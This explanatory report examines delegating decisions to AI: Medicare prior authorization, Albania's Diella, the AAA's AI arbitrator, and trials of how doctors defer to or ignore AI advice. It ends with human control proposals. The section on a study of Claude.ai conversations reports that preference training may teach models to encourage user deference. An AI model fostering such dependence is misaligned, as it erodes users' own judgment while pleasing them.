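Delays can cause permanent harm even when a patient wins an appeal. In the Washington hospital association's April survey of 16 hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. One provider told CMS about watching three patients cry while they waited for approval to have spinal fractures treated. An elderly patient who loses rehabilitation after a broken leg may become too weak to walk again, and therapy that an insurer approves three months later may not help.

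In an American Medical Association survey that EFF's complaint cites, 24% of doctors said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient, such as hospitalization, permanent impairment or death. This figure reflects what doctors believe and doesn't measure how often such harm follows a prior authorization request.

CMS tried to limit this danger by choosing procedures that can usually wait and by allowing doctors to ask for a faster review. Approving everything would not be safe either, because unnecessary surgery can also do permanent harm. However, in a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding more urgent services later, including air ambulances and cancer treatment. One remedy for delays would be to treat a request as approved if the contractor misses the deadline, so that the contractor bears the consequences of its delay. Innovaccer's temporary policy of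 approving everything suggests that this is technically easy.

### Can Congress end the program?

WISeR would be fairly easy to withdraw now, because Medicare's regional processors still handle claims and Medicare operates without the program in the other 44 states. A private insurer that relied on software for millions of decisions a year would probably need to hire many more clinicians before it could stop using the software.

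In May 2026 GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains that such a finding can open a faster route to repeal. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal resolution. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that kept the program running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents can try again in the next spending bill. Unless they succeed, the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more regions and services before then.

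## Albania's AI minister and the AI arbitrator: formal authority given to a machine

In September 2025, Albania's government gave the title of minister to a chatbot that had not yet decided anything, whereas American health insurers tend to call their software a guide and say that clinicians make the decisions. Two months later, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that runs a private alternative to the courts, introduced an "AI arbitrator" for some construction disputes. In both cases, a person still signs the result. The arbitrator matters more for now, because it drafts awards that courts will enforce and can rarely correct.

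### What Diella's title means in law

Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. MercoPress (2025) reported that it would manage and award all public contracts, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

The official texts give Diella a much smaller role. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by a decree of September 12, and Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes the decree's second article, which makes the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence called Diella. Begaj then named 16 ministers, and Diella was not among them. The Albanian Government's published list of people sworn in mentions Diella only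 in the entry for Rama.

Journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, and he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025). DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Rama had to give up some of his own time when the government played a video of the avatar in parliament on September 18. He told the members that this was the only time Diella could address them, according to the speech on the Albanian Government website.

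Diella therefore has a title but no legal power of its own. Rama answers for it politically, and the commission in charge of each tender awards the contract. In a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that "the competent commission" would still make the final decision, based on information from Diella. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes him as saying, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" Within two weeks of the announcement, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the research group AlgorithmWatch had concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government.

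There is no public sign that Diella has decided any tenders. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert who saw no evidence in February that it had become more than a chatbot. (The court case concerns an actor who says she licensed her face and voice only for the website assistant.) On November 17, 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella was still being prepared for its role in it. The government's account of the event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says decision-making would "remain human".

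The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In an October headline, Abc News reported that she had promised it "within autumn" (*Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, 2026). That could mean autumn 2026, but the later date fits better with a system that nobody has built yet. The government has also announced a second virtual assistant for procurement, called Gjoni (Kokonozi, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026).

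### What a losing bidder could do

In a speech at the justice ministry, published by the Albanian Government, Rama explained what Diella is for. Officials can rig a tender by writing its requirements to suit one company, and Diella is supposed to prevent this. Rama's example, from before his party took office in 2013, was a tunnel tender that required bidders to have experience with musical systems. Officials can also favor some bidders when handling the many certificates they submit, so Diella would collect these documents itself from more than 40 public registers. The Albanian parliament laid some of the groundwork before Diella was publicly known. Kuvendi i Republikës së Shqipërisë's *Për disa shtesa dhe ndryshime në ligjin nr. 162/2020* (2024), an amendment to the procurement law, defines a bidder's "virtual dossier", which the procurement system assembles with the help of other electronic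 systems.

A company that loses a tender can currently complain to the Public Procurement Commission, which is separate from the body that awarded the contract, and can then go to the administrative courts. Nothing in Diella's appointment removes this right. Rama has also promised that every step will be recorded and that anyone can review the process manually. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan in which a procurement expert reviews each of Diella's recommendations before it becomes official.

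This design is good in principle, but it would change what a bidder has to prove. Suppose a tax register wrongly shows that a road builder owes money. Today the builder can attach a certificate showing that it has paid. Once Diella fills in the dossier, the commission would see an unpaid tax bill, and the builder might learn of the mistake only after losing. The same entry could disqualify it from every other tender that month. A record of each step would not reveal the error, because Diella would have read the register correctly. The builder needs a chance to see and correct the dossier before the commission decides.

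Bidders may also be too afraid to appeal. Albanian prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports this, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. AKSHI, the state IT agency that developed Diella, issued the tenders. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Nobody had been indicted by August, and the contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders.

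### How the AI arbitrator reaches an award

In arbitration, two parties agree, often in a contract signed years before any dispute, that a private arbitrator will settle it instead of a judge. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator to construction disputes that both parties agree to have it decide on documents alone, without a hearing.

The AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey, and drew on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The parties upload their claims and evidence. The software summarizes each side's position, and the parties can correct the summary before the case goes further. The software then weighs the evidence, applies the contract and the law, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues it as the final award.

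Letting parties correct the summary improves on many human proceedings, where a party may learn only from the judgment that the judge misunderstood its argument. The parties make these corrections before the software weighs the evidence, so they depend on the human arbitrator to catch mistakes the software makes at that stage.

How much protection this arbitrator gives depends on whether they read the file before the draft, so that they can form an independent view. An arbitrator who starts from the draft will probably check the documents it cites and may never open the ones it leaves out. The fee creates some pressure to start from the draft, since the service is supposed to be cheaper than ordinary arbitration and most of the saving has to come from the arbitrator's hours.

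The AAA began with a narrow class of cases and announced that it would extend the system in 2026 to other industries and larger claims. To judge whether this is going well, it would be more useful to know how often the human arbitrators change the software's proposed outcome, and how often they would have decided differently without seeing it, than to know the number of cases.

### Why a court will not correct a wrong award

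Suppose a contractor claims $60,000 for extra drainage work. The contract requires the owner's written approval for any extra work, which the owner gave in an email on page 412 of the file. The software misses the email and drafts an award rejecting the claim. The human arbitrator checks the clause, finds no approval among the documents cited in the draft, and signs.

The contractor can ask a court to set the award aside, but the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 allows this only for corruption or fraud, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or arbitrators exceeding their powers. A court can also correct an obvious arithmetic error. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that these grounds are the only ones the Act provides and that the parties cannot add to them by contract. Some lower courts still overturn awards for "manifest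 disregard" of the law, which generally means that the arbitrator knew the rule and chose to ignore it. In a 2013 case, the Supreme Court said that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands even if it is a bad one.

Overlooking an email fits none of these categories. The arbitrator did not refuse to hear the evidence, since it was in the file. Manifest disregard depends on what the decision-maker knew, which is hard to define when software wrote the draft. The contractor might argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers by leaving the decision to a machine. John LaPaglia, a consumer, made a similar argument in 2025 when he asked a federal court in California to set aside an award that he said an arbitrator had written with ChatGPT. Unlike LaPaglia, who had expected a human to decide, the contractor agreed in advance to the AI.

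The contractor's best argument may be that the human arbitrator never really reviewed the draft. But the party challenging an award has to prove such misconduct, and American courts seldom let anyone question arbitrators about how they reached a decision. In the Uber case, by contrast, the Amsterdam judges expected the company to show that its reviewers had done their job.

The rule of finality developed for human arbitrators whom both sides had chosen and were willing to trust. If a person signs the AI arbitrator's award, the rule also covers the software's mistakes, although no legislator decided that it should. Parties can agree to the AAA's optional appeal procedure, which lets a second panel correct serious errors of law or fact. However, they have to think of this before they know who will lose, and it adds to the cost they chose the AI arbitrator to reduce.

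### The case for letting the machine decide

Fighting a $60,000 dispute can easily cost more than $60,000. Without a way to get a reasoned decision in a few weeks for a modest fee, a small contractor may have to write off the debt. A larger opponent gains most from delay, so speed is partly a matter of fairness. Software can also decide similar cases more consistently than human arbitrators, who differ in temperament and get tired.

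The main argument for giving software authority over public contracts is that it would reduce corruption, because software has no relatives or friends among the bidders. Rama made this point, citing how many personal connections people in the region have, and it is a serious one in a small country where the official and the bidder may have gone to school together. But people choose the software's data and write its instructions, and they can change both. A company that once had to bribe a different official for each tender might need to bribe only one engineer. Kayser-Bril warned of corruption "on a new scale" for this kind of reason, and the charges against the heads of AKSHI make the risk more than theoretical.

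Rama's figures also weaken the case for giving Diella authority. In the November speech he said that contracts negotiated directly, without an open competition, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In Scan TV's *Procurement with AI, the government launches the project for the new system*, he put the share of contracts with a single bidder at 23.5%, against 32.3% in the EU. If these figures are right, Albania made most of this progress with ordinary rules and electronic tendering, before Diella handled any tender. Software could make rigging harder still without any power to award contracts, for instance by flagging a tunnel contract that requires musical experience and publishing the warning for journalists and rival bidders.

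### Danaher's objection

Suppose the machine wrongly awards 2% of contracts where a human commission wrongly awards 10%. Its decisions could still lack legitimacy, according to *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) by the legal philosopher John Danaher, who took the term "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithm, from the sociologist A. Aneesh. On Danaher's view, the people subject to public decisions must be able to take part in making them and to understand the reasons for them. Algorithms that outperform people may be too complex for people to follow, so a society that keeps choosing the better results gradually gives up participation and understanding.

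Danaher adapted the argument from David Estlund, a political philosopher who had asked why a democracy should not hand power to those who know best. Estlund's reply to the expert was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Citizens may reasonably refuse to obey someone whose superior knowledge they have no way to recognize. Danaher thought the same could be true of a machine with superior knowledge. He doubted that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers might be unable to follow what they were reviewing. He also doubted that tools to help people keep up would solve it, because the tools might be just as hard to understand.

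The argument is weaker for arbitration than for government, because two construction firms that choose the AI arbitrator have taken part in the decision that matters most to them, how to settle their dispute. This defense would weaken if the system spread to consumer contracts, where people click "agree" to an arbitration clause they have not read. The argument is also weaker for routine purchases. Few Albanians want a say in which company supplies the printer paper, and many would gladly give up that say in exchange for an honest price. They may feel differently about whether the state builds a tunnel or a hospital, and whoever sets the requirements and price limits for tenders partly decides that.

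### Are human experts any easier to understand?

A common reply is that human arbitrators cannot fully explain their decisions either, and people still accept them. In a 2019 article, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers do not meet. An arbitrator with 30 years' experience may look at photographs of a cracked wall and see at once that the foundation is to blame, without being able to explain exactly how they know. Psychologists have found that people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own reasons.

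This reply refutes the simple claim that opacity makes a decision illegitimate. Written reasons are useful even if they do not describe how the writer reached the decision, because readers can check whether the award describes the contract clause accurately and whether the evidence supports the award. They can check the AI arbitrator's draft in the same way. In one respect, software is easier to examine than a person. A tester could give it the same dispute a thousand times, changing the names, the amounts or the order of the documents, and see whether the result changed. A human arbitrator would not agree to this, and would remember the earlier versions. However, outsiders can run the test only if the software's owner lets them.

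The comparison between an opaque program and an opaque human expert fails when the program replaces a whole system of experts. Human opacity is tolerable partly because experts disagree with each other in ways that outsiders can see. If one arbitrator misreads a standard clause, others will read it correctly, and lawyers will notice the disagreement. But if one program drafts all the awards, it may misread the clause the same way every time, and the repeated error will look like settled practice.

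The assumption that the machine's results are good also has to be checked, which is hard when nobody can appeal. An arbitrator with a 2% error rate would look much the same from outside as one with a 10% error rate, especially as most awards are confidential. Even a good system whose decisions cannot be challenged would therefore need random audits, as Medicare's unappealed refusals do.

### What comes with finality

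Every legal system has to make some decisions final. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court in 1953 that its members were "infallible only because we are final". One reason for finality is the cost of appeals. Suppose 6 of 100 awards are wrong, each mistake moves $40,000 to the wrong party, and an appeal costs the two sides $20,000 in total. If all 100 losers appealed, the parties would spend $2 million to correct at most $240,000 of mistakes.

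AI changes this calculation because software that can decide a case cheaply can also review one cheaply. At $500 an appeal, the same 100 reviews would cost $50,000, which is well worth paying. The case for making small awards final gets weaker as AI arbitration improves, provided the reviewer would not miss the same email. A second run of the same program might well miss it, so the review should go to a different system or to a person who starts from the case file.

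Courts with human judges also publish their reasons, so lawyers and voters can criticize a decision that nobody can reverse. Arbitration mostly gave up this protection long before AI, since usually only the parties see the award. Albania could be more open, because tenders are public business, but IntelliNews noted in August 2026 that the government had not yet explained in detail how Diella would oversee them.

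Human decision-makers and AI systems can both be appointed, but appointment is a weaker check on AI. Parties to an arbitration can look up a human arbitrator's career, and the arbitrator must disclose ties to either side. The parties have no comparable way to examine the software, and a supplier can replace the model between cases without changing its name. An update to Diella would not need the new appointment that a new judge does, because the decree covers whatever Rama sets up under that name.

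A machine is easier to remove than a judge with life tenure, since Rama or the AAA could quickly switch theirs off. But the prospect of removal does not influence how the machine behaves. A human arbitrator who signs careless awards risks losing future work. Software has no career to protect, so any penalty has to apply to the people who supply it and sign off on its decisions. In Albania that ultimately means Rama, and a parliament is unlikely to bring down a government over one badly awarded road contract.

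Legislators can still change the rules in both cases. Albania's government approved another draft procurement law in November 2026, and parliament can limit Diella's role in it. Congress can amend the Arbitration Act, as it did in 2022 when it let people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court despite having signed an arbitration clause. By contrast, an AI that permanently interprets a constitution would also rule on any attempt to amend it. But new laws seldom reopen old arbitration awards. The British act that cleared the subpostmasters was a rare case of a law undoing past decisions, and it followed a public scandal, which private awards are much less likely to cause.

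Both delegations would be easy to withdraw in late 2026, because Albania still awards contracts through human commissions and the AAA still has a large roster of human arbitrators. The AAA's delegation could become harder to withdraw first. Small cases decided on documents are well suited to training new arbitrators, and if they train by editing the AI's drafts, the AAA may eventually have fewer people who can decide a case from the file alone.

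## Experiments on whether people still question the machine

Human reviewers, such as the arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award or the clinician who reviews a Medicare refusal, protect people only if they notice when the software is wrong and are willing to overrule it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research, warns that reviewers are not always consistent or effective. Researchers have tested whether people catch and overrule such errors most directly with doctors, often by giving them AI advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

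### Why people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt them. A radiologist who looks closely only at the areas the software has marked can make the second kind of mistake by missing a tumor elsewhere.

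In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained over-reliance as a problem of attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People have limited attention, and a machine that is usually right seems to need little of it. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes checking each case and catches 80% of the errors. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, the reviewer finds an error about every 21 hours. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the reviewer finds one about every 208 hours, or more than five working weeks. Few people could stay alert for that long while finding so few errors.

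Working conditions make this worse. The registration of one trial on MedPath lists time pressure, fatigue, financial incentives that reward speed, and the feeling that responsibility is shared with the machine. Clerks can also blame the software for a mistake they made by following it, but have to explain a mistake they made by overruling it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. Reviewers who see only a fraud score or an averaged income are in this position because they have nothing to check it against.

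### Doctors who received wrong advice

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they made mistakes in most cases when the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated, and it erred so often that the figures cannot be applied directly to a real clinic.

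A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

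Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each. But the trial had no group working without AI, and doctors who received a wrong recommendation got it in place of a correct one, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice.

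Pathologists did better in a randomized trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). They examined lung tissue with and without AI, and the errors they faced were the software's own. In 5,264 observations with AI, they adopted a wrong output to the patient's detriment 12 times, or 0.2%. This rate is low partly because the software was wrong in only 120 observations, and the pathologists were misled in 10% of those. When software rarely errs, an overall harm rate is a poor measure of how vigilant reviewers are.

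### Good advice that people ignore

People also make mistakes by distrusting a machine that is right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both errors in the same doctors. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, 736 decisions in total. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own.

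In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. The doctors switched to the correct answer in 110 of these and ignored good advice in 61. In another 48 decisions the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. Distrust therefore cost more correct answers than excessive trust did, mainly because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. The counts also make it possible to work out how other ways of choosing the final answer would have performed:

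| How the final answer is chosen | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| The correct answer whenever either had it | 692 | 94.0% |

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar gap with an older model. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of the 50 doctors in their trial. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources. The doctors with access to GPT-4 may have ignored good answers or asked it poor questions.

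Earlier research on American judges also found that people can resist a machine's advice. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the judges changed their decisions at first but later drifted back toward their old habits.

### When the machine is better than its reviewer

The dermatologists would have done better on average by accepting every one of CORA's answers. But then nobody would have caught any of its 92 mistakes, and there would have been no point in having a doctor review them. This problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose the software is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability *c*. When it is right, the reviewer replaces its answer with a wrong one with probability *f*. Review improves accuracy only if

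(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, or *f* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes. The reviewer makes the results worse overall if they also change more than 5.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the software is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. As software improves, a reviewer who used to make the results better can therefore start to make them worse, even if they are as careful as before.

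In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that parts of medicine may soon reach this point. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their evidence. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors partly blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when told it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

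One author runs an AI health company and another has invested in OpenAI, so both have a financial interest in the essay's conclusion. Most of the evidence also comes from simulated cases. A doctor who reads the same written case as the software loses the important advantage of being able to examine the patient and ask another question. As with Medicare appeals, review is most likely to remain useful where the reviewer can get information that the software does not have.

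Average accuracy also leaves out some reasons for having a reviewer. It counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who wrongly overturns ten minor decisions and prevents one death appears to do harm. A person may be able to give the claimant reasons and take responsibility for the result. These are good arguments for keeping a person who can overrule the machine, but they do not help that person decide when to do so.

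A reviewer may rarely override the software because it is excellent or because the reviewer has stopped reading the files. A random audit, like the one suggested for Medicare refusals, could show which is true if it included cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine.

### What has helped reviewers

A warning about the particular case can help. In the randomized trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test and, for each recommendation, saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval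 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a useful gain for a cheap change, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The deliberate errors may also have made the warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. Three other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has planted, but they may make the same unplanned mistakes as ChatGPT, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

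Explanations have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Citations had mixed effects on the dermatologists. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. But when CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer 35% of the time if they thought a source supported CORA's, and 92% of the time if they did not. A source that seems to support a wrong answer is therefore probably worse than no source, although the 35% and 92% figures rest on only 48 decisions and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random.

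The dermatologists formed their own view before they saw the machine's, which seems a sensible precaution, but they still gave up 17 correct answers out of 48. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial that gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but neither automatically beat AI alone.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that reviewers need time, information, incentives and real mental engagement to contest an output. The trials mostly varied the information. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still deferred, so time alone is not enough. Protecting reviewers from blame may matter more in an office than in an experiment, where nobody loses a job for disagreeing, but these trials did not test that protection.

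### Personal decisions handed to a chatbot

Nobody requires users of a consumer chatbot to follow its advice, so their conversations offer some evidence of how far people defer by choice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. This definition is narrower than the loss of social influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

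A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. A user who asks "should I send this now?" shows mild potential for distorted action, while one who hands over many decisions across different parts of life shows severe potential. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient for a four-level scale, because a rating of moderate passes even if the human chose severe.

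Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. For distorted beliefs about reality, it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research, gives about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for distorted beliefs would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

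In many of the worrying conversations, users asked the AI to decide for them and seldom pushed back. Some sent romantic messages that Claude had written word for word. A few came back to say they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

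Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, though The Decoder notes that this pattern reversed in some cases. Companies use people's preferences to train their models, and a model trained to please users in the moment may learn to encourage deference. In data from users who submitted feedback, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the kind of user who submits feedback may have changed.

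The study does not establish that most users are giving up their own judgment. It covers one company's product for one week, and it counts conversations, so it cannot show whether a person gradually stops making decisions alone. It does suggest that user satisfaction is a poor safeguard, because some of the people who defer most are pleased with the result.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

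Sharma and colleagues do not treat every lost skill as disempowerment. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars loses little while GPS works. Deskilling matters when the tool fails, or when people want to take back work they have delegated and need staff who can still do it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma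 in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused when working without it.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the doctors' earlier rate without it. AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the patients may have been different.

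Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal after a few unusually good months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for preventing cancer, hardly changed.

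Later studies have not confirmed the result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that was not statistically significant. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Afterward it was 36.3%, which was no real improvement on the original rate after adjusting for differences between the patients.

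The doctors in the Norwegian trial had stopped using AI, while those in the Polish study were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial could also have missed a small effect, especially because some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection in colonoscopies without AI kept improving, particularly among those who were already good at it. However, the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) concludes from the same data that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths, because they found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. If this is right, the danger is in how doctors search while the AI is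 on, and switching it off would solve the problem.

On present evidence, a clinic could probably stop using this kind of AI without lasting damage. If the whole Polish decline were real, doctors would miss adenomas in about 600 more patients out of every 10,000 until their attention recovered. That would be a serious harm, but a clinic could reduce it by having doctors work without AI on some days before switching the AI off.

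Experienced doctors can recover a skill because they once had it, but the outlook is less certain for people who learn with the machine from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies, although the study followed only six doctors. A polyp detector also leaves trainees much to do, including steering the instrument and judging what the detector has marked. They would have much less to practice with software that delivers a finished diagnosis or arbitration award.

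Deskilling would also weaken review long before anyone tried to withdraw the software. Reviewers who can no longer do the work have little basis for disagreeing, so they override the software less often. A manager could easily conclude that the software has improved and lay off the reviewers.

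## Proposals to keep delegated authority recoverable

An organization may keep the legal right to take decisions back from a machine but lose the people who could make them. Several proposals try to prevent this. The "Manchester Compact" has the most political backing, and British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on it. It mainly concerns the companies that build advanced AI, while researchers' proposals deal more directly with what a society or an agency must keep to be able to withdraw a system.

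### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations should rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can see when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
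- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI does good, for example in science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham was most concerned about AI that improves itself with little or no human direction. He said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

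Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency and will host a summit in Manchester in November 2027. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) warns that this timetable could change dramatically. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain would pass an AI law after an international agreement, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

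The government's statement does not define "control", much as the nuclear powers did not when they promised human control over their weapons. Control could mean approving each decision, being able to switch a system off, or only setting its goals. The statement also does not specify who would hold control, which AI systems it would cover, whether the Compact would bind anyone, or what would happen to a country that broke it. A benefits agency could buy a model whose developer had passed every check and still give claimants no way to contest a refusal.

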